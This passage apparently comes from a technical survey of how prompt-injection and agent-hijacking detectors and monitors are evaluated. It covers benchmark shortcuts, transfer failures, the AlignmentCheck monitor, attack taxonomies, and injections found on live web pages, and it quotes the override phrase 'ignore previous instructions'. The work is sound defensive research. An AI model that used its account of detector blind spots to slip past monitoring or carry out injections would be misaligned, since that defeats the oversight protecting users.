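The behaviour detector does not take tool names as input, so its score does not change with coverage. The combined detector scores higher than the behaviour detector on familiar tools and lower on unfamiliar ones. A straight line between the measured points puts the crossing at about 53% coverage. The sequence detector drops from 0.936 to 0.674 as coverage falls, and it falls behind the combined detector between 77.5% and 48.3% coverage.

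The combined detector's score is a weighted sum of its features. When the traces contain none of the tools it counts, every tool count is zero, so the tool part of the sum is the same for every trace and the ranking depends only on the ten behavioural features. The behaviour detector ranks these traces better using the same ten features because it learned weights for those features alone, while the combined detector learned weights that work well alongside tool counts.

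The added number affects the threshold. The detector measures each tool count relative to its training average, so a count of zero still changes the score. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, the missing counts multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. In the test with hidden names, the false-positive rate rose from 19.2% at full coverage to 65.7% at zero coverage.

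The sequence detector has a special code for unknown tools, but no training trace contained that code, so the network never learned how to respond to it. At zero coverage, the detector flagged 73.7% of harmless traces, compared with 4.5% at full coverage.

Dropout, which hides some of the inputs during training, gives a detector practice with missing information. For the sequence detector, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown code 20% of the time. For the combined detector, they added a second copy of the training data with every tool count set to zero. They then tested the detectors on domains whose tools were all new. The averages over the five domains are:

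| Detector | AUROC, familiar domain | AUROC, new domain | AUROC, new domain, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.832 | 0.840 | – |
| Combined | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.834 |
| Sequence | 0.933 | 0.693 | 0.808 |

Without dropout, the order of the detectors reverses completely. Dropout recovers about half of the loss for both the combined and the sequence detector, and it doesn't lower the sequence detector's score on familiar tools. Abbasi and colleagues find that dropout removes the reversal between the sequence and combined detectors and leaves the combined and behaviour detectors nearly tied. But the behaviour detector still scores higher than the sequence detector with dropout in each of the five new domains, so the reversal is much smaller but the original order is not fully restored.

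A detector's threshold can fail in a new domain even if its ranking stays accurate. The step detector can process an unfamiliar tool name like any other text, and its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in new domains. But its recall fell to 34.5% in banking, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% on web tasks.

AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out AgentDojo's environments one at a time, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector.

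Splitting the data by task tests a detector on unfamiliar tools only if different tasks use different tools. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, used a benchmark where tools differ between tasks. A detector based on tool names and similar data had an AUROC of 0.898 when training and test traces shared tasks and 0.640 when they did not. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in a domain use the same tools, and holding out tasks made no clear difference.

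### Training on AgentDrift, testing on AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift on the AgentDojo runs. For comparison, they trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks they had not seen:

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
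| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All five AUROCs in the middle column are consistent with chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones at its AgentDrift threshold. Most of the designs can separate AgentDojo's hijacked runs from its benign ones when trained on AgentDojo (last column), so the poor results in the middle column come mainly from what the detectors learned from AgentDrift. The behaviour detector is a partial exception, since its features work only moderately well even after training on AgentDojo.

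The experiment doesn't show that generated data caused the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and the two datasets also differ in their attacks and in how they define a hijacking. Nobody trained a detector on AgentDojo and tested it on AgentDrift, or trained one on a set of recorded runs and tested it on an unrelated set of recorded runs.

### Surface cues in both benchmarks

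The text detector's results suggest that word choice reveals the label on each benchmark. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used separate instructions, with one worked example, for each kind of trace, and the model repeated some of the wording. The word "2026" occurs in 74.2% of benign training traces, 4.6% of hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. In 28.9% of the injected tool outputs, the attacker's address is at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com. The packet counters in the DARPA simulation similarly revealed attacks through a side effect of how the researchers produced them.

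Pinjari and Saint-Germain had checked for shortcuts with a simple classifier based on six features, including suspicious keywords and outside recipients. It caught 55.4% of hijacked traces, and they concluded that keyword shortcuts could not solve the benchmark, but the result showed only that those six features were not enough. The text detector caught 76.3% without flagging any of the 825 harmless test traces, and its AUROC of 0.999 means a lower threshold would have caught nearly all the hijacked traces with few false alarms.

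When Abbasi and colleagues removed obvious cues by masking names or deleting all digits, the text detector's AUROC changed by at most 0.001, so the differences it detects must be spread over many words. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that looking up a trace's invented user and contacts in the training data predicted with 86.1% accuracy whether it was hijacked. But when Abbasi and colleagues made new splits with no shared users, no detector's AUROC fell detectably.

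On AgentDojo, a detector can separate hijacked runs from benign ones almost perfectly by searching for the attack text. At least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs, 94.7% of failed attacks and no benign runs. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, so searching for these phrases scores (1 + 0.996 − 0) / 2 = 0.998. The rule detects attempts at known attacks but barely detects whether the agent obeyed, since it would score only (1 + 0.996 − 0.947) / 2 ≈ 0.52 at distinguishing hijacked runs from failed attacks.

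### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The model isn't given tool outputs, so it never sees the injected text. On AgentDojo, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, far above every detector trained on AgentDrift. On AgentDrift, the Llama version scored 0.856, below four of the five trained detectors.

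Checking whether an action serves the user may transfer between benchmarks better than relying on learned word patterns. But Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so the result there may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance.

A good ranking still doesn't guarantee usable alerts. The monitor flags a trace if it objects to any step:

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
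|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, the two versions have almost the same AUROC, but Claude's alerts are about three times as likely to be correct as Llama's. The 95% interval for Claude's precision is wide, from 20.3% to 59.1%, partly because there are only 392 benign runs. On AgentDrift, Claude raises more false alarms than Llama. Llama may have an advantage there because a model from the same family wrote the traces.

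Some of the false alarms on AgentDrift may also be reasonable. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's example of a hard negative, the user asks the agent to summarise an e-mail thread for colleagues, and the agent's message includes an instruction to transfer $5,000 to a vendor. The example is labelled benign because the recipients are colleagues and the message fits the task. A monitor given only the request and the actions cannot check whether the instruction came from the thread.

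### Eleven earlier evaluations

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including those by Zavrak and by Pinjari and Saint-Germain. In test sets with both attacks and benign traces, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a threshold-free measure such as AUROC. Six neither tested the detector on a second benchmark nor compared it with one trained on the target data. The other five did these things only in part, for example by taking the benign traces from one source and the attacks from another. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some studies.

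Readers can often correct for the high share of attacks themselves. Rearranging the precision formula gives the false-positive rate from a published precision p, recall r and attack share π:

f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

The simple classifier that Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested has a precision of 77.8% and a recall of 55.4% on a test set in which 44.2% of the traces are hijacked. Its false-positive rate is therefore about 12.5%. If only 2% of traces were hijacked, its precision would be about 8%, assuming the same mix of benign traces, hard negatives and failed attacks as in the test set.

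## How much of the attack space prompt-injection benchmarks cover

A detector can do well on one prompt-injection benchmark and fail on the next. A much larger benchmark, or several combined, would include more attacks but may add few new kinds of attack. To find out how many, testers have to describe how prompt injections differ and check which of those variations each benchmark contains.

### Nine dimensions of prompt injection

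Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They consider the user's task and the system as well as the injected text, because the same words can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another. For example, suppose a document contains an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent asked only to summarise the document should not follow that instruction, but an agent whose user told it to carry out the document's instructions should.

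| Dimension | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats the source as untrusted | The system trusts the source |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack | Several texts each supply a part |
| Visibility | The user can see the text | The text is hidden from the user |
| Readability | A person can read it directly | It needs decoding or translating |
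| Condition | The instruction always applies | It applies only if something else is true |
| Agent's state | No lasting change | Changes the agent's memory, settings or skills |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to the user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content of its actions or answers |
| User's task | The attack disrupts it | The attack leaves it intact |

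Attacks in the second category generally take more work to construct or need a system with extra features, such as a memory.

Chang and colleagues labelled nine benchmarks in this way:

- AgentDojo, with its simulated offices and banks
- IPIArena and LLMail-Inject, which contain attacks that people wrote for public competitions
- WASP, which tests agents that use web pages through a browser and hides some of its attacks in the page's code
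- AgentPI, which concentrates on attacks that distort the data an agent handles
- DualView, which puts attacks in trusted sources
- Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo, which attack an agent's memory
- StepJack, which splits each attack over several texts

Most of the benchmarks consist largely of visible, readable, unconditional attacks that fit in one text and make no lasting change to the agent. Attacks that differ in any of these ways come mainly from benchmarks designed to study them. Testing a detector only on AgentDojo therefore covers much less of the attack space than testing it on all nine benchmarks.

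The number of attacks in a benchmark is a poor guide to its coverage. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 unique attacks, but Chang and colleagues labelled it as four scenarios, because the scenario determines what the attacker wants the agent to do. This probably understates the benchmark's variety, since competitors may have encoded some attacks or made them conditional, and scenario labels would miss that.

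Counting categories one at a time can also hide large gaps. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 attacks with four goals, delivered in four forms:

| | E-mail | Web page | Table | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send money | 0 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete files | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Spread a false claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Every goal and every form appears, but only 4 of their 16 combinations do. If a detector misses all the attacks in tables, the tester can't tell whether the detector has trouble with tables or with instructions to delete files, and another 1,000 attacks in the same four combinations wouldn't help.

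The nine dimensions have two categories each and form 36 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Chang and colleagues found that 19 of these combinations (13%) occur in none of the nine benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that pair one dimension's second category with another's, 15 are missing, compared with 4 of the other 108.

The figure of 13% makes coverage look better than it is. A collection that contains both categories of every dimension must include at least two of the four combinations for each pair of dimensions, so it can miss at most 72 of the 144. Two attacks, one in the first category of every dimension and one in the second, would be enough to cover half. These benchmarks miss 19 combinations, which is 26% of the most they could miss.

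Chang and colleagues also count a combination as covered if at least one benchmark includes it, even with very few attacks. Trojan Hippo, for example, has only five distinct attack texts in their labelled data, so each miss lowers measured recall by 20 percentage points. By the stricter definition of coverage, which requires enough samples to measure detection, more than 19 combinations are probably missing.

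To test whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office environment and had a language model rewrite each one to be conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at content. An attack with all three properties might tell the agent to misreport an invoice's total, but only if the user asks about paying it. The researchers then tried the original and rewritten attacks on an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna.

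None of the original attacks succeeded, even without a defence, so they could not be used to compare defences. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded without a defence. Three succeeded when a small prompt-injection detector screened the inputs, and three succeeded against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions. But the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the detector. Eight attacks succeeded against MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task.

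These numbers are too small to rank the defences by how many attacks they stopped. The experiment also lacks a control group of attacks that the same model rewrote without changing the three properties, so better writing may explain some of the new successes. Still, every defence would have scored perfectly on the original 40 attacks, and so would a system with no defence.

### What happens when researchers pool datasets

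Pooling datasets can fill gaps, but a detector can then take a shortcut by learning to recognise which dataset a sample came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include indirect injections, harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety rules. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a text.

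The usual way to test such a classifier is cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the samples, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. As a result, samples from the same dataset are in both the training and the test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester prevents this overlap by training on all the datasets except one and testing on that one, repeating this for each dataset.

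Fomin did this with four language models and measured AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance:

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four score almost the same in cross-validation, with Llama slightly behind, but on a new test dataset Llama does much better than either Qwen model.

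The make-up of the pool helps explain why cross-validation gives such inflated scores. After Fomin merged two related datasets, the pool had 17. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. These eleven hold 61% of the samples (64,042 of 105,034), and a detector can label them correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. In the six mixed datasets, it could guess whichever label is more common. Based on the published dataset sizes and shares of attacks, this rule would be right about 90% of the time without any knowledge of what an attack looks like.

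AUROC can overstate such a detector's performance even more. If it scored every sample by the share of attacks in that sample's dataset, its AUROC would be about 0.97, higher than any of the four results on new datasets. The same rule wouldn't work in leave-one-dataset-out testing, because the detector wouldn't know the share of attacks in the held-out dataset.

The datasets are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time using one set of features from Llama and 89.1% using the numbers the main attack classifier relies on.

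This shows that the attack classifiers could have used the shortcut, but not how much they did. When Fomin removed 14 features that depended heavily on particular datasets, AUROC hardly changed. Accuracy also fell on new datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, where knowing the source is less useful. On one dataset split evenly between the two, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other samples from that dataset and 69.1% when it had trained on none of them. The differences a classifier learns between attacks and harmless text in one dataset may not hold in another.

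The AUROC of 0.912 may slightly understate how well each classifier ranks inputs, because it combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. This doesn't affect the results for single datasets, many of which are poor. The Llama classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent but labelled only 63.1% of BIPIA's samples correctly, although both benchmarks contain indirect injections. With the smallest Qwen model, the detection rate on InjecAgent was 0%. In a taxonomy with a single cell for indirect injection, either benchmark would be enough to fill it.

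A dataset left out of training can still be too easy a test if the training data includes a similar one. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of the requests in the two combined, but it caught 44.6% when both were left out. The first figure is a better guide to performance on another collection of harmful requests, and the second to performance on a type of attack the detector has never seen.

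### Why many attacks can amount to a few

Attack counts are also misleading when many of the attacks are variations on one another. Suppose a test set has 1,000 injections, made by rewording each of ten templates 100 times, and the detector catches 900. If the injections were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be about 88% to 92%. But the detector may have caught every version of nine templates and none of the tenth. That result is closer to catching 9 of 10 attacks, for which the interval is 55% to nearly 100%.

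Most cases lie between these extremes. If each template has m versions, n attacks are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how similar the detector's results are within a template. It is 0 if the versions agree no more than unrelated attacks do, and 1 if the detector always catches all of them or none. For the 1,000 injections, a ρ of 0.5 gives 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20.

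In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim keep all the paraphrases of an example in the same data split, so that a detector can't train on one version and be tested on another. But the paraphrases in the test set are still similar to each other. A language model generated 39% of the test injections by rewording others. The best detector trained for the study had an F1 score of 0.997 on the generated test examples and 0.983 on the rest.

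Repetition may also make a collection of attacks less useful for training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two tools that write injections automatically, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning, which rewards the tool whenever an attack works. The researchers aimed them at two small language models on 560 practice tasks and trained each model to resist the attacks that had succeeded against it. They then tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three other kinds of attack and recorded the worst result:

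| Model and training method | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked after training (of 40) | Attacks from PISmith | Tasks hijacked after training (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 | 7,132 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 4,282 | 6 | 7,132 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 | 1,783 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct behaviour | 1,671 | 6 | 1,783 | 8 |

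PISmith found more attacks against both models, but training on its attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only one of those differences is larger than two tasks, so this is weak evidence that the larger collections were worse, but better evidence that thousands of extra attacks did not bring a large improvement. The test was also unusually hard, because the researchers chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen model, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

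He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to changes in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety feature by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, so a count of distinct texts would treat these altered copies as new attacks.

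To measure the variety of strategies each attack tool finds, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explains attacks that the tool did not write. Against Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine stages, though it kept collecting attacks. A new tool that receives an extra reward for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60.

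The comparison probably favours the new tool, because the tool was trained using the same kind of rating. All the attacks in the comparison belong to one family, which imitates chat formatting, so the scores may not hold for other kinds of injection. But the method is promising for test sets, because it could show when adding more attacks no longer adds new strategies.

### Injections on live web pages

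The benchmarks so far contain attacks written by researchers, their programs and competition entrants. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injections that people had put on real websites. They searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. After checking the matches, they were left with 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

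Many of these are copies. The injections follow 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of them, and the ten templates found on the most pages account for 73%. What looks typical depends on whether one counts injections or the websites (hosts) they appear on:

| Template | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 (22.8%) | 373 (18.3%) |
| Tell a story about a topic | 1,463 (9.5%) | 2 (0.1%) |
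| Send the user to another website | 1,262 (8.2%) | 1 (0.05%) |
| Repeat a fixed text indefinitely | 1,023 (6.6%) | 1,018 (49.9%) |

One template makes up less than 7% of the injections but appears on half of the hosts. The host count depends on where the researchers searched. Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 must come from the two server search engines. Neither column shows the mix of injections an agent would encounter, because that also depends on which pages the agent visits.

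The web injections have very different aims from the attacks in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which are all meant to make an agent take some action for the attacker. On the web, roughly 4,000 of the injections are meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI visitors, so nearly half are there to help site owners control or detect bots. About 1,500 others are meant to improve or damage someone's reputation. Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion, and instructions meant to keep agents away. It found few attempts to steal data, none very sophisticated, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

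Benchmarks also differ from the web in where the attacks appear. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found are in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata, but hidden attacks are rare in the benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined. The way software converts a page to text determines whether a detector receives a hidden instruction, so a test that supplies only the visible text would leave out a common way of delivering injections.

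The searches can't show how varied web injections are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly tell the model to abandon its task, but they searched mostly for phrases that do this. Google also searched for popular phrases and warns that it may have missed unusual ones. Both searches would probably miss a polite instruction that fits the topic of the page, as well as anything on a site that requires a login.

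Many of the matches were harmless, which matters when choosing benign test inputs. In Common Crawl, only 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%) were real injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news reports about prompt injection. A detector that flagged every page containing one of the phrases would therefore be wrong about most of them.

Known injections are also very rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, about eight in a million. If an agent read pages from the archive at random, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise roughly 1,240 false alarms for every page with a known injection. The true share of pages with injections must be higher, but it would have to be more than a thousand times higher for most flags to be correct.

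Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections on 13 language models. The models followed them at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the format preserved the page's structure. Missing one of these injections may therefore do no damage. If a company wants to stop harmful actions, AgentDojo's bank-transfer attacks could be more relevant than the most common injections on the web, even though they are less representative.

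Testers also disagree about whether some of the harmless instructions are attacks. For *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas removed BIPIA's instructions to do ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. Liu counted such instructions as attacks in the comparison of fifteen detectors. Many of the web injections contain similar instructions, such as to write a story or an editorial, although most also include an instruction to ignore previous instructions. Recall on the web collection would therefore depend a lot on whether the tester counts them as attacks.

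### Test sets for particular kinds of failure

A benchmark can also include a separate test set for each way a detector might fail. Besides its main test set, *PIDS-Bench* has sets for disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects, unfamiliar formats, and harmless text that resembles an attack. A fifth set has more equal numbers of six attack types, such as role-play and encoded instructions.

Dividing the attacks by type revealed no serious weakness. DistilBERT, a small language model that Shire and Kim trained as a detector, caught at least 96% of each type. Dividing them by subject gave very different results:

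| Subject | DistilBERT, recall | DistilBERT, false-positive rate | Word-frequency detector, recall | Word-frequency detector, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the injections about programming, and both detectors flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts. DistilBERT's F1 score over all four subjects was 0.889, which doesn't show that it made opposite mistakes on programming and legal texts. Its error rates varied a lot between training runs, so its false-positive rate on legal texts is especially uncertain.

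The results by attack type and by subject may differ partly because the attacks came from different sources. The attacks sorted by type come from the main test set, which resembles the training data, while a language model wrote new injections for each subject. A fairer comparison would test all six types within each of the four subjects. At 50 injections for each of the 24 combinations, that would take 1,200 attacks.

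A threshold set on one test set may also not work well on another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas set the thresholds of three detectors to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of attack. Across the detectors and test sets, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. All three did badly when instructions hidden in a document changed the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in code or another language. They usually gave these instructions a probability close to zero of being attacks, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have caught many more.

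The best detector can change with the test set too. For *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on the same small collection of 694 prompts and tested them on three others. They compared macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts:

| Test set | Best detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model | 0.75 |
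| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | Word frequencies alone | 0.81 |
| A mixed collection of injections and harmless prompts | Sentence meaning combined with rules about structure | 0.73 |

The word-frequency detector scored only 0.50 on the harmful requests, but it came first on the prompts with suspicious words, where one would expect it to do badly. That first place may be due more to the test set than to the detector, because the injections and the harmless prompts came from different datasets. Any consistent difference in vocabulary between the datasets would help the detector, even one unrelated to attacks.

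LLM Guard, a scanner that Akinrele and Gowda did not train themselves, also scored very differently on the two test sets. It scored 0.72 on the mixed collection, almost as high as the best detector, but 0.45 on the prompts with suspicious words. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught none of the injections in the second set.

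## Weighting and reporting results across attack types

A single recall figure gives each attack type some weight, even when nobody has chosen the weights. Software testers have argued about a similar choice since the late 1970s. Some want to test a program on the inputs its users are most likely to give it, while others want to test every kind of input it accepts.

### Expected use or every class of input

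The engineer John Musa taught developers to begin with an operational profile, which lists a program's main functions and how often people use each one. Developers then allocate test cases and testing time according to this profile and how critical each function is, as Williams (2014) explains in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. Partition testers instead divide all possible inputs into classes and run at least one test from each.

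*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two textbooks. One, from 1978, recommended that the final check of a program use random testing, which ignores classes and draws inputs from the whole range. The other, from 1979, called random testing "probably the poorest" method.

Researchers compared the two methods by their chance of finding at least one failure, meaning an input that the program handles wrongly. For an attack detector, a failure is a missed attack, so the failure rate θ is 1 minus recall. If the tester runs n tests in total, with nᵢ of them in class i, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the chances are

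random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing: 1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Either method can be far better than the other. Suppose 91% of attacks belong to one common type and 1% to each of nine rare types, and a tester has time for ten tests:

| What the detector misses | Chance of finding a miss, ten random attacks | Chance of finding a miss, one attack of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack of one rare type | 10% | 100% |
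| 20% of the common type | 87% | 20% |

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos of programs with less extreme patterns of failure. The inputs fell into 25 or 50 classes, and partition testing ran one test in each. About 2% of the classes had failure rates above 98%, and the rest had rates below 4.9%. Random testing did almost as well as partition testing with the same number of tests, and 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests.

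Hamlet and Taylor found this hard to believe and varied the simulation in many ways, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing's advantage grew when they made the failure-prone classes less likely to come up at random. They concluded that dividing the inputs helps when some classes isolate likely failures, and that covering everything does little in itself to find failures.

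Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced simulation with proof. One of their results, as Chen and colleagues state it, is that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all k classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. With equal sizes, θ is the average of the θᵢ. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so

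Π (1 − θᵢ) ≤ (1 − θ)ᵏ

and partition testing has the smaller chance of finding nothing. With unequal classes, it can do much worse, as in the second row of the table. Chen and colleagues extended the guarantee to unequal classes by running tests in proportion to class size. In the example, that would mean 91 tests of the common type for every test of a rare one. The argument continued after these proofs, and *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) rejects some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing.

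Finding a failure and estimating how often a program fails are different goals. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a tester needs about 4.6 million random tests from ordinary use, all without a failure, to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) add in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that the method that finds failures most readily can leave a program less reliable after repairs than another method would, if users would rarely encounter the failures it finds.

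These formulas also hold for attack detectors, but an operational profile is harder to justify for attacks than for ordinary software. Chen and colleagues list three objections to such profiles: developers of new software often don't know how people will use it, usage changes, and different users behave differently. All three apply to attacks too. Attackers, unlike most software users, also have a reason to look for inputs that the detector gets wrong. Expected use is a much better guide for harmless inputs, because the people who send them are rarely trying to set off an alarm.

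### Four sets of weights

Suppose type k makes up a share pₖ of the observed attacks, the detector's recall on it is rₖ, and a successful attack of that type does harm hₖ. A tester with K types can summarise the results in at least four ways:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Observed mix | Σ pₖ rₖ |
| Equal weight per type | (1 / K) Σ rₖ |
| Weight by harm | Σ pₖ hₖ rₖ / Σ pₖ hₖ |
| Worst type | the lowest rₖ |

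Guo and colleagues published enough detail to try all four on malicious agent skills. For four scanners, they give recall on each behaviour with at least 15 skills in the wild set:

| Scanner | Malware delivery (609 skills) | Credential theft (33) | Data theft (18) | Privilege escalation (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.3% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Cisco, with language model | 100.0% | 72.7% | 77.8% | 100.0% |
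| Sentry, full | 97.0% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 72.9% | 60.6% | 77.8% | 100.0% |

The harm column in the next table assumes, for illustration, that credential theft and data theft each do ten times as much harm as the other two behaviours.

| Scanner | Observed mix | Equal weights | Weight by harm | Worst behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 90.7% | 32.9% | 58.7% | 6.7% |
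| Cisco, with language model | 98.1% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 72.7% |
| Sentry, full | 96.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 81.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 73.0% | 77.8% | 70.5% | 60.6% |

Cisco's scanner comes first on the observed mix, and Sentry's comes first under the other three rules. VirusTotal is ahead of AI-Infra-Guard only on the observed mix.

Even with equal weights, the overall score depends on how the researchers divided attacks into types. If malware delivery and credential theft are the only types, AI-Infra-Guard scores 66.8% and VirusTotal 54.2%. The researchers could instead split malware delivery into Windows and macOS versions, making it two of three types. With the same scanners and attacks, and assuming each scanner's recall is the same on both versions, VirusTotal would then lead by 69.3% to 68.8%.

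The taxonomy in MalSkillBench can be weighted equally in several ways. Six of its behaviours act on the agent's reasoning, and they occupy 18 of the 108 cells. They would have 17% of the weight if every cell counted equally and 40% if every behaviour did. Ordinary recall on the generated set gives them 29%, their share of the generated skills.

**Weighting by harm** follows the same idea as Musa's use of criticality. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out of their analysis, but note that one could apply the analysis separately to failures at each severity level. Hamlet and Taylor, despite their doubts about partition testing, consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures that may be too rare to appear in ordinary use.

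Someone has to put a number on harm, but a tester can leave that choice to readers by publishing the ratio at which the ranking changes. In the example, Sentry's scanner overtakes Cisco's once the two kinds of theft do more than 4.5 times as much harm as the other behaviours. AI-Infra-Guard overtakes VirusTotal at 5.25 times. A company that puts the ratio at 20 doesn't need to settle whether it is really 15 or 25, because both values are above these thresholds.

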